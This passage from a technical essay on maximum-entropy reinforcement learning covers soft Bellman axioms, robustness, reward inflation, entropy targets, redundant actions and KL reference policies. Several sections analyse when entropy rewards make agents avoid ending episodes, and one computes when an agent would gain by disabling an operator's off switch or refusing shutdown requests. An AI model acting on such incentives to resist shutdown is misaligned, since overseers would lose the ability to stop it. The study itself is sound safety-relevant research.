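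Pitis answers by separating chance from choice. Chance covers outcomes that the environment imposes, and there he keeps Independence. He adds dynamic consistency, which requires an agent's ranking of two plans that begin with the same action to agree with its ranking of what follows. These axioms, extended to states where the agent will itself choose, give the familiar rule that an action is worth its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. For the agent's own choices he drops Independence and imposes four other conditions:

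- Policy IIA, short for independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values, and other available actions make no difference.
- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the state would lose if that action disappeared.
- Policy monotonicity: a better action always has a higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

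He proves that, with at least three actions and a discount factor below 1, an agent satisfies all of this if and only if it follows the Boltzmann policy and the soft Bellman equation at some temperature above zero.

The first step is to derive the policy. Policy IIA implies that the odds of choosing a over b are some function of the difference in their values. The odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so adding differences must multiply the odds. Only an exponential function does that, which gives the Boltzmann policy. This step does not yet determine the value of the state.

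Value IIA supplies the rest. Let f(p) be the value a state loses when an action of probability p disappears. One can build a state with three actions by starting with one action and adding the other two in either order, and the total must come out the same. Together with the Boltzmann probabilities, this leaves only one possibility:

f(p) = −alpha · log(1 − p)

This is the value lost when an action is removed, which was derived earlier from the soft value. Pitis instead derives the soft value from this loss. With three equally good actions, adding the second to the first is worth f(1/2), or 0.69 alpha, and adding the third is worth f(1/3), or 0.41 alpha, for a total of alpha · log 3.

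#### Who could reject Value IIA

Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption and that much of the argument depends on it. The axiom excludes exactly the view that someone sceptical of the option premium would hold, which is that spare actions are worth nothing. An agent with this view that picks evenly among equally good actions loses nothing when one is removed, whether it started with two or three. But each action has a probability of 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, and Value IIA does not allow the same loss to go with different probabilities.

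Several reasonable agents break the axiom in this way. An agent with one-step entropy regularization does because it values a state at the average of its Q-values. An agent with a kappa of 1 in Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model does because it places no value on having an extra action that is equally good. A designer could choose either, and the agent would still treat chance consistently.

Apart from ties, a pure reward maximizer satisfies Value IIA, since it takes an action with certainty if losing that action would lower the state's value and never takes it otherwise. But it violates policy monotonicity, because it gives all inferior actions a probability of zero even when some are much better than others. Someone who sees nothing wrong with never taking inferior actions can therefore keep the hard Bellman equation. Policy IIA also has well-known problems when some actions are near-duplicates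 of others.

Pitis concludes that choosing between the soft and hard equations is a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. He says the axioms don't explain why that ability is valuable. They also don't set the temperature, so one more good action could be worth a trivial amount of reward or a large one.

He does offer an informal reason for the premise. If a random policy and an outside lottery lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent should like the policy at least as much, because it could still change its mind. This is persuasive for an agent that is still learning, but it is then the same as Kreps's argument, and the value of being able to change one's mind should shrink as the agent learns. The option premium shrinks only if someone lowers the temperature or the action values move apart. If an agent knows everything relevant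 and will never have a reason to deviate, the premium could be zero and the agent would still like the policy at least as much as the lottery.

Pitis also suggests deriving the premium from errors in an agent's estimates, since repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates may produce errors that are roughly Gumbel. But unlike a real shock, an estimation error doesn't change an action's value. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated, but it receives the action's true value. The premium would then describe how much the agent overrates states with many options, which is not a good reason to build it in.

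### Protection against a changed reward

Robustness offers a more practical defence. In Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, the maximum entropy objective turns out to equal a worst case over a set of altered rewards. An imagined adversary picks any policy q and changes the reward to

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) − alpha · log q(a|s)

The set contains one such reward for every possible q. (Eysenbach and Levine set alpha to 1.) For any policy pi, the lowest expected total reward the adversary can force equals the expected original reward plus alpha times the entropy of pi. This is because the average of −log q(a|s) under pi equals the entropy of pi plus KL(pi || q). The adversary minimizes this average by setting q equal to pi, which makes the KL term zero.

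Their example has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. When alpha is 1, an agent that always takes the better action is guaranteed only 2, because the adversary can put nearly all of its reward increase on the action the agent never takes. The maximum entropy agent takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary's best response makes both actions worth 2.31, so the agent is guaranteed 2.31. Under the original rewards, the same agent would average 1.73.

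The equivalence is exact, but the set of rewards is unusual. When actions are discrete, −log q is never negative, so every reward in the set is at least as high as the original. The adversary can only raise rewards, and it hurts the agent by raising them most for actions the agent rarely takes. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward in the set would put some below the original, and in a problem of fixed length the best policy would stay the same. Either way, the policy protects against neglecting an action that turns out to be better than expected compared with the others. This is sensible if the designer is unsure about the reward, but it doesn't protect against an arbitrary mistake in it.

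The set of rewards also builds in the preference for states with many actions. In a state with one action, q must be 1 and the adversary adds nothing. In a state with eight equally good actions, it must add at least alpha · log 8 on average if the agent picks evenly. Someone who doubts that the extra actions make the second state better will doubt this set of rewards for the same reason. Eysenbach and Levine note that other measures of entropy lead to other sets, so the result translates an entropy bonus into a worst case but doesn't show that this worst case is the one to worry about.

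The same paper gives another interpretation, in which the agent doesn't know its task and must keep trying until it succeeds. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. A policy that always looks left will never find the cookie if it is in the right jar. If the agent can't remember failed attempts, the policy with the fewest expected attempts chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability. It looks left two times out of three and needs 1.8 attempts on average. A maximum entropy agent will do this if its reward for each jar is half the logarithm of that jar's probability and alpha is 1. Randomness is useful because the agent has no memory; an agent that remembered looking left could then look right, and would need only 1.2 attempts on average.

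In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) extend the analysis to changes in how the environment responds to actions. They prove a lower bound on performance, but it holds only if the agent trains on a different, pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of the original reward plus a term for the environment's randomness. They state that maximum entropy training isn't robust in this sense for the same reward it trains on.

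Their simulations were nevertheless encouraging. In one, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then placed an obstacle in the way. The agent trained on reward alone always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum entropy agent took many routes and often got around it. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, both agents coped when the hole moved slightly, but only the maximum entropy agent still succeeded when an adversary moved it by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. In another pushing test, with the disturbance midway through the task, only the agent with the highest temperature withstood the larger disturbances.

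These experiments are more direct evidence for the benefits of varied behaviour than for those of valuing future choices. In the puck task, Eysenbach and Levine compared Soft Actor-Critic with TD3, which maximizes reward alone. The two agents therefore differed both in how randomly they acted and in whether entropy counted towards their values. Yu and colleagues separated these differences in their experiments, which suggest that an agent can be robust without counting entropy towards its values.

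## When does the entropy reward give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down?

An agent that has shut down makes no more choices, so it earns no more entropy reward. Shutdown is an absorbing state, and its soft value is just the reward that comes with it. The soft value of every other state also includes the entropy of the agent's later choices. If that entropy is positive, the agent gets extra reward for as long as it keeps running.

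### Nine ways to continue and one way to stop

As an illustration, give an agent ten actions at every step. Nine of them lead back to a state with the same ten actions, and the tenth stops the process for good. No action brings any reward, and gamma is 0.99. The soft Q-value of stopping is 0 and that of continuing is 0.99 · V, so

V = alpha · log( 9 · exp(0.99 · V/alpha) + 1 )

The 1 comes from the stop action. If it is negligible, V/alpha equals log 9 + 0.99 · V/alpha, which gives V/alpha = 100 · log 9, or about 220. The other term inside the logarithm is then about 10⁹⁵, so the 1 is negligible. The agent stops with probability exp(−V/alpha), which is roughly 10⁻⁹⁵ at each step. Only the ratio V/alpha appears in the calculation, so the answer is the same at any temperature above zero.

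The same agent would stop 10% of the time if it used Boltzmann choice over hard values, because all ten hard values are zero. One-step entropy regularization gives 10% for the same reason. A KL penalty towards uniform action also gives 10%, because an agent that follows its reference policy gains nothing by continuing.

How strongly the agent avoids stopping depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. With a gamma of 0.9, the chance of stopping is about 3 in 10 billion per step. With 0.5 it is 1.2%, and with 0 it is back to 10%. The number of continuing actions also matters, but even one is enough to make the agent avoid stopping. If one action continued and one stopped, an agent with a gamma of 0.99 would stop about 3% of the time rather than 50%. All the entropy here comes from choosing between continuing and stopping, and the agent can make that choice again only if it continues.

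A pure reward maximizer would stop immediately for any positive reward, because waiting only discounts it. The agent with the entropy reward is as likely to stop as to take any other single action when the reward for stopping equals 0.99 · V. All ten actions then have the same Q-value, so V is alpha · log 10/(1 − gamma). At a temperature of 0.1, V is 23.0, so the reward for stopping has to be about 22.8.

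| Reward for stopping (alpha = 0.1) | Chance of stopping at each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 10⁻⁹⁵ |
| 20 | about 3 in a billion |
| 21.6 | 1% |
| 22.8 | 10% |
| 28.8 | 50% |
| 45.0 | 90% |

The reward needed for a given chance of stopping scales with alpha, so at a temperature of 0.001 a reward of 0.228 would have the same effect as 22.8 does here. Without any reward for stopping, though, lowering the temperature leaves the agent just as unlikely to stop. A designer could also penalize the agent by 0.228 for every step it continues, which affects its choices in the same way as a reward of 22.8 for stopping.

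Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) analyze a similar problem in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*. Their agent has n actions that loop back to the same state and one that exits. Every action brings the same reward r, and future rewards are not discounted. The agent exits with probability 1 − n · exp(r/alpha), where alpha is the temperature. With nine loops and a temperature of 0.1, it exits 55% of the time when r is −0.3 and about 10% of the time when r is −0.23. If r is at least −alpha · log 9, or about −0.22, the value of looping is infinite.

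They also built a task in which an agent crosses a grid with n dimensions and loses 1 for every step before it reaches the far corner. It can move forwards or backwards along each dimension, so it has 2n actions. At a temperature of 0.4, the time to finish became very large once there were more than six dimensions. This is as expected, because the largest possible entropy reward per step, 0.4 · log(2n), rises from 0.99 with six dimensions to 1.06 with seven, which is more than the agent loses per step.

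As a remedy, Mohammadpour and colleagues divide the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there. The entropy reward in the grid then never exceeds 0.4 per step, regardless of the number of dimensions, and the agent comes fairly close to the shortest path. But this only limits the reward for continuing and doesn't remove it. In the example with nine ways to continue, the remedy changes only the temperature, so the chance of stopping is still about 10⁻⁹⁵.

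### The chain and the walking robot

Yu and colleagues tested the effect in trained agents, including the one on the five-node chain. That agent picks a number between −1 and 1. It moves right, towards the end of the chain, if the number is at least 0.8, and left otherwise. With alpha fixed at 0.2, the entropy reward for acting at random exceeds the step penalty of 0.05 by about 0.09 per step. With a gamma of 0.99, this surplus adds up to about 9 if the agent continues forever, and an agent that finishes gives it up.

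This agent's failure to finish in nearly every episode is weak evidence by itself, because an agent choosing uniformly at random would rarely succeed either. Only a tenth of the action range moves the agent right, so a random agent would need about 9,200 steps on average to reach the end, and Yu and colleagues counted an episode as a success only if it took at most 50. Better evidence comes from their comparison of three versions of Soft Actor-Critic, each run with nine random seeds and otherwise identical settings. The standard version includes entropy in its values. SACLite leaves entropy out of the values but keeps it in the policy update, so it is a form of one-step entropy regularization. SACZero keeps entropy in the values but subtracts a running average to centre the entropy reward on zero.

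SACLite and SACZero both learned to finish at the fixed temperature, while the standard version made almost no progress and its value estimates kept rising. In a second test, the temperature started at 0.2 and the algorithm adjusted it during training. The standard version eventually finished every time, but it took longer to learn because the agent gains by continuing until the entropy reward falls below 0.05 per step.

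Yu and colleagues also changed the last node so that reaching it no longer ended the episode. With an adjustable temperature, all three versions now did equally well and spent 47 of the 50 steps at that node. This supports their explanation that the problem comes from adding entropy to the reward before an episode ends but not after. They call this effect reward inflation.

Their more realistic example is BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that earns up to 300 for walking to a distant point. If it falls, the episode ends and it loses 100. The temperature started at 1 and the algorithm adjusted it from there. After about a million steps of training, most episodes of the standard version began to last the full 1,600 steps allowed. At two million steps, Yu and colleagues found the robot doing the splits on the ground without moving forward.

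The entropy reward started to shrink at about 1.2 million steps and was very small by two million, yet the robot took a long time to abandon the splits. So a temporary reward for continuing can have effects that outlast it. The splits probably had another cause too, because doing them also avoids the penalty for falling, and Yu and colleagues say that SACLite and SACZero quickly abandoned the behaviour. The entropy reward seems to have made it last much longer.

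Over five million steps, the standard version learned more slowly than SACZero and ended up performing worse. On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACZero did worse than SACLite. Centring removes the average entropy reward but not the differences between states, so an agent still gains by reaching states where its entropy is above average. In the example with nine ways to continue, the agent is in the same state at every step, so there are no such differences, and centring would bring the chance of stopping back to 10%.

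An agent's performance on other tasks doesn't reliably show how strongly it avoids ending an episode. On four standard locomotion tasks, three of which end early if the robot gets into a bad position, all three versions performed about equally well. On two tasks in which a robot arm moves a box, the standard version did much worse than SACLite, even though those tasks have no terminal state. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes for this gap: the average entropy keeps changing during training, which makes the values harder to learn, and the entropy reward can distract the agent from its task.

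### Later evidence

Later experiments support the advice to leave entropy out of the values, but they provide less evidence about whether agents avoid endings. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) removed entropy from the values of an agent with discrete actions and left everything else unchanged, including the automatic temperature adjustment. Performance improved substantially across 20 Atari games with five seeds each, and the change also helped on 20 other console games with more actions. When the temperature was fixed and tuned separately for each game, the agent could do well with or without entropy in the values.

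Entropy over discrete actions is never negative, so the standard agent in these games always received some entropy reward for staying alive. But Asad and colleagues compared scores rather than episode lengths, and players often score in Atari games by staying alive. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the agents prolonged their episodes to get more entropy reward.

Standard Soft Actor-Critic still works the way Yu and colleagues criticized. In the equations in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026), every state the agent visits contributes an entropy bonus, while a step that ends the episode contributes only its reward. Some recent designs adjust the bonus. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation* (2024) normalizes the entropy in the values, citing Yu and colleagues' point about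 changing averages. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a bonus that is zero when the agent is exactly as random as the designer intended, though using entropy only in the policy update generally worked better in its experiments.

### When the entropy reward favours stopping

With continuous actions, the entropy reward can be negative. If an agent picks a number uniformly from a range of width w, its entropy is log w. This is 0.69 for a range from −1 to 1, zero for a range of width 1, and negative for anything narrower. An agent with negative entropy loses a little reward at every step until it is shut down, so the entropy reward gives it no reason to avoid shutdown.

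The width of a range depends on the unit of measurement, so the sign of the entropy can too. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of an engineer converting a robot's acceleration from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared. Each value becomes about 11,800 times larger, which adds log 11,800, or about 9.4, to the entropy of each action dimension. The robot can do exactly what it could before, but at a temperature of 0.1 it now receives an extra reward of 0.94 per step for each dimension.

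Like any constant added at every step, this matters only if the agent can stop. Take a continuous version of the earlier example, in which the agent picks a number from a range of width w and the top tenth of the range stops the process. With no reward and a gamma of 0.99,

V = alpha · log( w · (0.9 · exp(0.99 · V/alpha) + 0.1) )

| Width of the range | Chance of stopping at each step |
|---|---|
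| 2 | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 91% |

Every row could describe the same machine with the same controls, in different units. An agent that sampled its actions from a Boltzmann distribution over hard values would stop 10% of the time in every row.

Yu and colleagues mention that negative entropy can make an agent end its task too early, but their experiments on the chain and the walking robot concern positive entropy. Imitation learning provides evidence for both cases, with a different per-step bonus. In a method called GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish an agent's behaviour from recorded demonstrations, and the agent earns reward for behaving like the demonstrations. Depending on the formula, this reward can be always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares the two. With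 positive rewards, the agents failed to learn any of the tasks, and every episode ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well if completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with other possible endings, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign.

### What the usual entropy target implies

Most users of Soft Actor-Critic don't choose the temperature, alpha, themselves. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a rule that raises alpha when the policy's average entropy is below a target and lowers alpha when the entropy is above the target. The paper sets the target to minus the number of action dimensions. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has six, so its target is −6.

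In their algorithm, each dimension of the action lies between −1 and 1, so the entropy per dimension is at most 0.69. A target of −1 requires much less randomness than this maximum. *TAAC* (2021), which describes another algorithm for continuous control, calculates that this target equals the entropy of a uniform choice over 18.4% of the range.

An agent that meets this target has negative entropy on average, so the standard setting eventually penalizes it for continuing. With six action dimensions and a temperature of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.6 per step. This is harmless in HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, but a robot that could end its own episodes would have a reason to do so. Early in training, when its policy was still close to uniform, the same robot would have had a reason to prolong them. The entropy reward changes sign when the policy is about as random as a uniform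 choice over half the action range. In Yu and colleagues' walking experiment, the target was about −1.6 per dimension, and the robot learned to do the splits while its entropy was still positive.

The entropy reward, whether positive or negative, is proportional to alpha, which usually falls a lot during training, so it may be small next to the task reward by the end. The entropy target also applies only to the average across states. Some states can have positive entropy while others have strongly negative entropy, and the agent still gains by moving to the states with positive entropy.

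The penalty for continuing is arguably an accident of how Haarnoja and colleagues derived the algorithm. They started from the problem of maximizing reward while keeping entropy at or above the target. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment*, a short preprint by Ben You (2023), shows that this problem implies a term of alpha · (entropy − target) at each step, and that the usual equation for the Q-values leaves out the target. With the target included, the entropy term would on average neither reward nor penalize an agent for continuing if it met the target exactly.

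Haarnoja and colleagues assumed a fixed number of steps, so the missing term is a constant that no action can change. The preprint argues that leaving it out also distorts exploration. This is doubtful when the number of steps and the temperature are fixed, because adding the same constant to every Q-value leaves a Boltzmann policy unchanged. But the omission matters if the agent can influence when the episode ends.

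Mohammadpour and colleagues found that the usual target has a further problem: it ignores how wide the range of allowed actions is. If an action can vary only between −0.005 and 0.005, its entropy is at most log 0.01, or about −4.6, so no policy can reach a target of −1. The rule then raises alpha without limit. Because the entropy is negative, the penalty for continuing grows with alpha, and an agent that could stop would have an ever stronger reason to do so.

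Discrete actions avoid the change of sign, because designers usually set the target entropy to a positive fraction of log n, where n is the number of actions. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) tracks the temperature in two Atari games, with targets of 1% and 50% of log n. When the policy could not become predictable enough to reach the low target, the temperature fell exponentially, which would soon make any entropy reward for continuing negligible. When the policy reached the higher target, the temperature showed no long-term decline. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, the higher target is about 1.1, so an agent that reached it would keep receiving an entropy reward of about 1.1 times the temperature for every step it survived.

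### From ending an episode to resisting an operator

None of these tasks contains an operator, a shutdown command or an agent with a model of either. The chain ends when the agent finishes its job, and the walking robot's episode ends when it falls or arrives. The agents could prolong an episode only by putting off the goal or staying in a safe position. The experiments therefore show that an entropy reward can make an agent avoid ending an episode, even by succeeding, but they don't show resistance to human control.

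The soft Bellman equation predicts that an agent will resist shutdown under some conditions. Suppose none of an agent's ten actions ends the episode, but after each step an operator shuts the agent down with a probability of 1%, whatever it does. With no task reward, a temperature of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.99, the agent's soft value is 11.6, compared with 23.0 if there were no operator. If it had a single chance to disable the off switch, it would gain by doing so as long as that meant giving up less than about 11.5 in reward. Agents using the other three soft formulations would gain nothing from disabling the switch, because all their values are zero with or without the operator.

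An agent can act on this difference only if its actions can affect the operator and it has learned that they do. If it can't affect the operator, the risk of shutdown works exactly like a lower discount factor and gives the agent no reason to resist.

The prediction also depends on how the training program records a shutdown. Yu and colleagues' agents lost no value when an episode reached its time limit, because the program calculated their values as if the episode had continued. If a program treated an operator's interruption the same way, the agent would not learn to expect a loss of entropy reward from being interrupted. The agent learns to expect that loss when the program records the shutdown as a terminal state, with a value of zero afterwards.

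## Which actions count as separate options, and does a reference policy change the count?

In the example with nine ways to continue and one way to stop, all nine continuing actions led back to the same state. The entropy reward depends only on how the agent spreads its probability over the available actions, so the nine actions count as nine options even if they are just different labels for one action.

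Suppose a room has ten buttons that all open the same door, and the door gives a reward of 1. The room's soft value is 1 + alpha · log 10, or about 2.15 at a temperature of 0.5. With a single button, it would be 1. Without discounting, an agent choosing between this room and one with three different doors, each with a reward of 1, would go to the buttons 10/13 of the time, or 77%. With thirty buttons, this would rise to 91%.

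### Red buses, blue buses and paraphrases

Pitis traces the problem to Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Duncan Luce's theory of choice. Economists usually illustrate it with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter should still drive half the time, but a Boltzmann policy over three equally good options gives driving a probability of only one third. The cause is Policy IIA, which keeps the odds between driving and the red bus the same when the blue bus is added.

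In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the one distinct response about 9%. Pitis also cites work by Xu and colleagues (2023) on reward models, which learn to score responses from human comparisons. Models trained under the same independence assumption systematically misranked responses when one category had many near-duplicates.

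Duplicates distort both the choice among the eleven responses and the value of getting to choose. The first distortion occurs in every Boltzmann policy, including one that uses hard values. The second occurs with an entropy reward, where the eleven responses add 2.40 alpha to the soft value, whereas two distinct answers would add 0.69 alpha. Only the second distortion gives an agent a reason to seek out situations with many ways of doing the same thing.

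### Counting outcomes instead of labels

An obvious repair is to reward the agent for unpredictable results rather than unpredictable actions. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the entropy of the action with the entropy of the next state, which they call transition entropy. They show that each action's contribution splits into two terms:

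g(s,a) = H(s'|s,a) + KL( P(·|s,a) || P(·|s,pi) )

Here P(·|s,a) is the distribution of next states after action a, and P(·|s,pi) is the average of that distribution over the actions the policy might pick. The first term measures the randomness of the environment. The second, the action redundancy term, is small when an action leads to about the same results as the policy's average. Averaged over the policy's actions, it equals the mutual information between action and next state, which is the quantity that empowerment maximizes. Baram and colleagues keep only the second term, because randomness the agent can't influence is useless for control and hard to estimate.

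In a deterministic world, the first term is zero and the second is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state. This total is 1 for the ten buttons, so the agent gets nothing for choosing among them. In the paper's simplest example, two of three actions lead to the same state. An agent that picks all three actions with equal probability goes there two thirds of the time, and its next-state entropy is 0.64. It would reach the maximum, 0.69, by giving the two duplicate actions a combined probability of one half.

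Computing these terms directly would require a model of the environment. Baram and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which action the agent took, given the states before and after. If q(a|s,s') is the probability the classifier assigns to action a, the redundancy term is the average of log( q(a|s,s') / pi(a|s) ) over next states. When the buttons are interchangeable, the next state carries no information about which one the agent pressed, so q equals pi and the logarithm is zero.

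Two algorithms use this idea. MinRed SAC is Soft Actor-Critic with the estimated redundancy term in place of action entropy. In MinRed Q-learning, whenever the agent tries an action, the algorithm also stores the experience under every other action that the classifier identifies as a plausible cause. The agent therefore learns about all the duplicates at once, and the algorithm doesn't need an entropy reward.

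The clearest test was a grid of four rooms with the start in the bottom right corner and the goal in the top left. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but the action list contained n copies of "right". As n grew, standard Soft Actor-Critic stopped reaching the goal and wandered near the start, while MinRed SAC still reached it. With 35 copies, the list has 38 labels, and an agent that picks evenly among them moves right 92% of the time. The failure may also have a second cause, because reaching the goal ended the episode. With 38 labels, an agent can earn an entropy reward of up to 3.64 alpha per step by staying away from the goal, compared with at most 1.39 alpha if the copies count once. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this reward from the bias towards moving right.

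Baram and colleagues also tested the idea without deliberately adding duplicate actions. In several Atari games, they gave the agent every sequence of two moves as a single action, and MinRed Q-learning did better than the standard algorithm, in some games by a wide margin. On simulated robots, MinRed SAC clearly helped when reward came only after the robot had travelled a certain distance, but made little difference when reward came at every step. These gains in exploration show that redundancy is common in ordinary action sets, but the experiments didn't measure whether agents had been seeking out redundant states for their value.

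Transition entropy has its own labelling problem, because it depends on which states count as different. If each of the ten buttons also lights a lamp of a different colour, and the state includes the lamps, the room has ten outcomes again and gets the full alpha · log 10. Because transition entropy looks only one step ahead, ten corridors also count as ten outcomes even if they meet again after two steps. A designer who wants to count only the options that matter has to specify which differences between states are important.

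### Grouping actions and charging for menus

The standard repair in economics is the nested logit model, which Pitis recommends when actions resemble one another. The designer sorts the actions into groups, called nests. Inside nest k, the agent makes a Boltzmann choice at a temperature alpha_k, which gives the nest a value of

V_k = alpha_k · log Σ_{a in k} exp(Q(s,a)/alpha_k)

The agent then makes a Boltzmann choice among the nests, using these values and the ordinary temperature alpha. If alpha_k equals alpha for every nest, the choice probabilities are the same as without nests. If alpha_k is lower, extra members add less to a nest's value, and as alpha_k approaches zero, a nest counts as one action, as good as its best member. With the ten paraphrases in one nest and the distinct response in another, the paraphrases get 91% of the probability when the two temperatures are equal, 76%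 when alpha_k is half of alpha, and 50% as alpha_k approaches zero. The method also needs a way to define the nests, and Pitis knows of no one who has developed a version for training language models on human feedback.

Another approach penalizes larger menus, as in Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model of choice aversion. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) applies this to road networks, where many routes share most of their streets but an ordinary logit model treats them as independent. The paper corrects for the overlap by adding a penalty at each junction based on the number of roads to choose from, and estimates the size of the penalty from GPS traffic data. In this model, a new road can leave drivers worse off even without congestion.

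The charge is cruder than nesting because it doesn't distinguish duplicates from different options. With kappa at 1, ten identical buttons are worth no more than one, and the same is true of ten different doors with the same reward. The charge also leaves choices within a menu unchanged, because it lowers the value of every action equally. It restores the even split if the commuter first decides whether to drive or go to the bus stop, but if the car and both buses are on one menu, the commuter still drives a third of the time.

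### Replacing entropy with a reference policy

A reference policy changes the count more thoroughly. Recall that the soft value of a KL-regularized agent is

V(s) = alpha · log Σ_a pi_0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/alpha)

The entropy reward gives the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With a reference policy, the sum becomes a weighted average, because the reference probabilities add up to 1. An average can't exceed its largest term, so V is at most the best action's value, max Q. It is at least max Q + alpha · log pi_0(a*), where a* is the best action.

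**A KL penalty gives no bonus for the number of actions.** If every action is worth q, the average is exp(q/alpha) and V is q, however many actions there are. In the earlier example, a state with eight actions worth 0.5 each overtook a state with one action worth 1 when the temperature rose above 0.24. With a KL penalty, their values are 0.5 and 1 at every temperature. Extra actions can even lower a state's value. Under a uniform reference policy with alpha at 0.1, adding seven actions worth 0 to a state with one action worth 1 lowers its soft value from 1 to 0.79, because the agent must depart from the reference to avoid the seven.

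**Duplicates can share one action's weight.** The average depends only on the total reference probability of a group of identical actions. If a designer splits one action into ten and divides its reference probability among them, the state's value and the group's total probability stay the same. But a reference policy that is uniform over labels gives each duplicate the same probability as any other action. The table applies all the repairs to Pitis's eleven responses, each worth q.

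| Rule | Chance of picking a paraphrase | Soft value minus q |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy reward | 91% | 2.40 alpha |
| Transition entropy, paraphrases lead to one state | 50% | 0.69 alpha |
| Nested logit, alpha_k half of alpha | 76% | 1.43 alpha |
| Menu charge, kappa = 1 | 91% | 0 |
| KL penalty, reference uniform over the eleven | 91% | 0 |
| KL penalty, half the reference weight on the distinct response | 50% | 0 |

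**Without reward, the agent follows the reference policy.** If all rewards are zero, V = 0 in every state satisfies the equation, and with gamma below 1 it is the only solution. All Q-values are then equal, so the agent's policy is pi_0. The agent has no preference between any two states, including shutdown, and it stops as often as the reference policy does. In the shutdown example, that was 10% of the time only because the reference policy was uniform over ten actions.

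Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues draw the same contrast for agents that receive no task reward. In their equations, each available action has a weight of 1 in the entropy objective's sum and a weight equal to its reference probability in the KL objective's sum, so only the entropy sum grows with the number of actions. In a grid world where agents must eat to survive, their KL agent with a uniform reference died very quickly.

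They describe the logarithm of the number of available actions, which the KL term subtracts from the entropy, as a penalty on states with many actions. It is the same penalty as choice aversion with kappa at 1. For an agent that acts uniformly, the entropy and the penalty cancel, so having many actions produces a net penalty only when rewards make the agent avoid some of them.

The cancellation fails if the reference policy covers actions that the agent doesn't have. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a reference policy that is uniform over the same list of actions in every state, even death, where the agent can only do nothing. A dead agent is then penalized at every step for departing from the reference. With nine actions on the list, alpha at 0.1 and gamma at 0.99, the total penalty for death is about 22, and the KL agent avoids death just as an agent with an entropy reward would. Ramírez-Ruiz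 and colleagues find such a reference policy hard to justify, but a programmer could accidentally create one by defining it over all actions and blocking some of them in certain states.

A reference policy also removes the dependence on units that made the entropy reward change sign for continuous actions. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) replaces the sum in the formula with an integral over any reference measure. Converting metres to feet rescales the policy's density and the reference density by the same factor, so the divergence between them doesn't change.

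### What the reference policy passes on

The KL-regularized agent still prefers some states to others because of what it could do there. Where outcomes are certain, every path ends and nothing discounts the future, substituting the equation into itself gives

V(s) = alpha · log E_0[ exp(return/alpha) ]

where E_0 is the average over the paths that the reference policy would take from s. At a high temperature, this approaches the reference policy's average return. At a low temperature, it approaches the best return that the reference has any chance of reaching. In between, the agent prefers states from which the reference tends to do well.

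With a uniform reference, a state's value therefore depends on the share of its actions that are good, not on how many there are. Suppose nine of the ten doors in one room give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, while in a second room only one door in ten gives 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the rooms are worth 0.95 and 0.25, and an agent whose reference gives them equal probability picks the first room 80% of the time. A room with 900 good doors out of 1,000 would be worth the same as the first.

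When every state has the same number of actions and the process never ends, a uniform reference doesn't change the agent's preferences between states. The robot that could live on an open floor or on a ledge values the floor 1.39 more under both the entropy reward and the KL penalty. So the penalty removes the bonus for having more action labels and for lasting longer, but the agent still prefers states where most actions are harmless.

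The agent also inherits the reference policy's biases. If the reference picks rooms with many exits nine times out of ten, so does the agent when nothing else distinguishes the rooms. Suppose the reference complies with a shutdown request 1% of the time. In a single decision where complying and refusing have equal value, the agent also complies 1% of the time, and complying must be worth 4.6 alpha more than refusing before it complies half the time. If the reference instead complies 99% of the time, refusing must be worth that much more before the agent refuses half the time. If the reference never complies, neither does the agent, however large the finite reward for complying.

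*Optimal Policy and Value Functions for KL regularized RL*, a blog post that derives these formulas, points out that the entropy reward adds a positive term to the value while the KL penalty adds a negative one, which changes how much an agent gains by staying alive. A KL penalty need not make agents seek an early end, because an agent can always avoid the penalty by following the reference policy. Its soft value is therefore at least the reward that the reference would collect, so if no reward is negative, continuing is never worth less than stopping with zero reward.

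### Entropy and KL terms in language-model training

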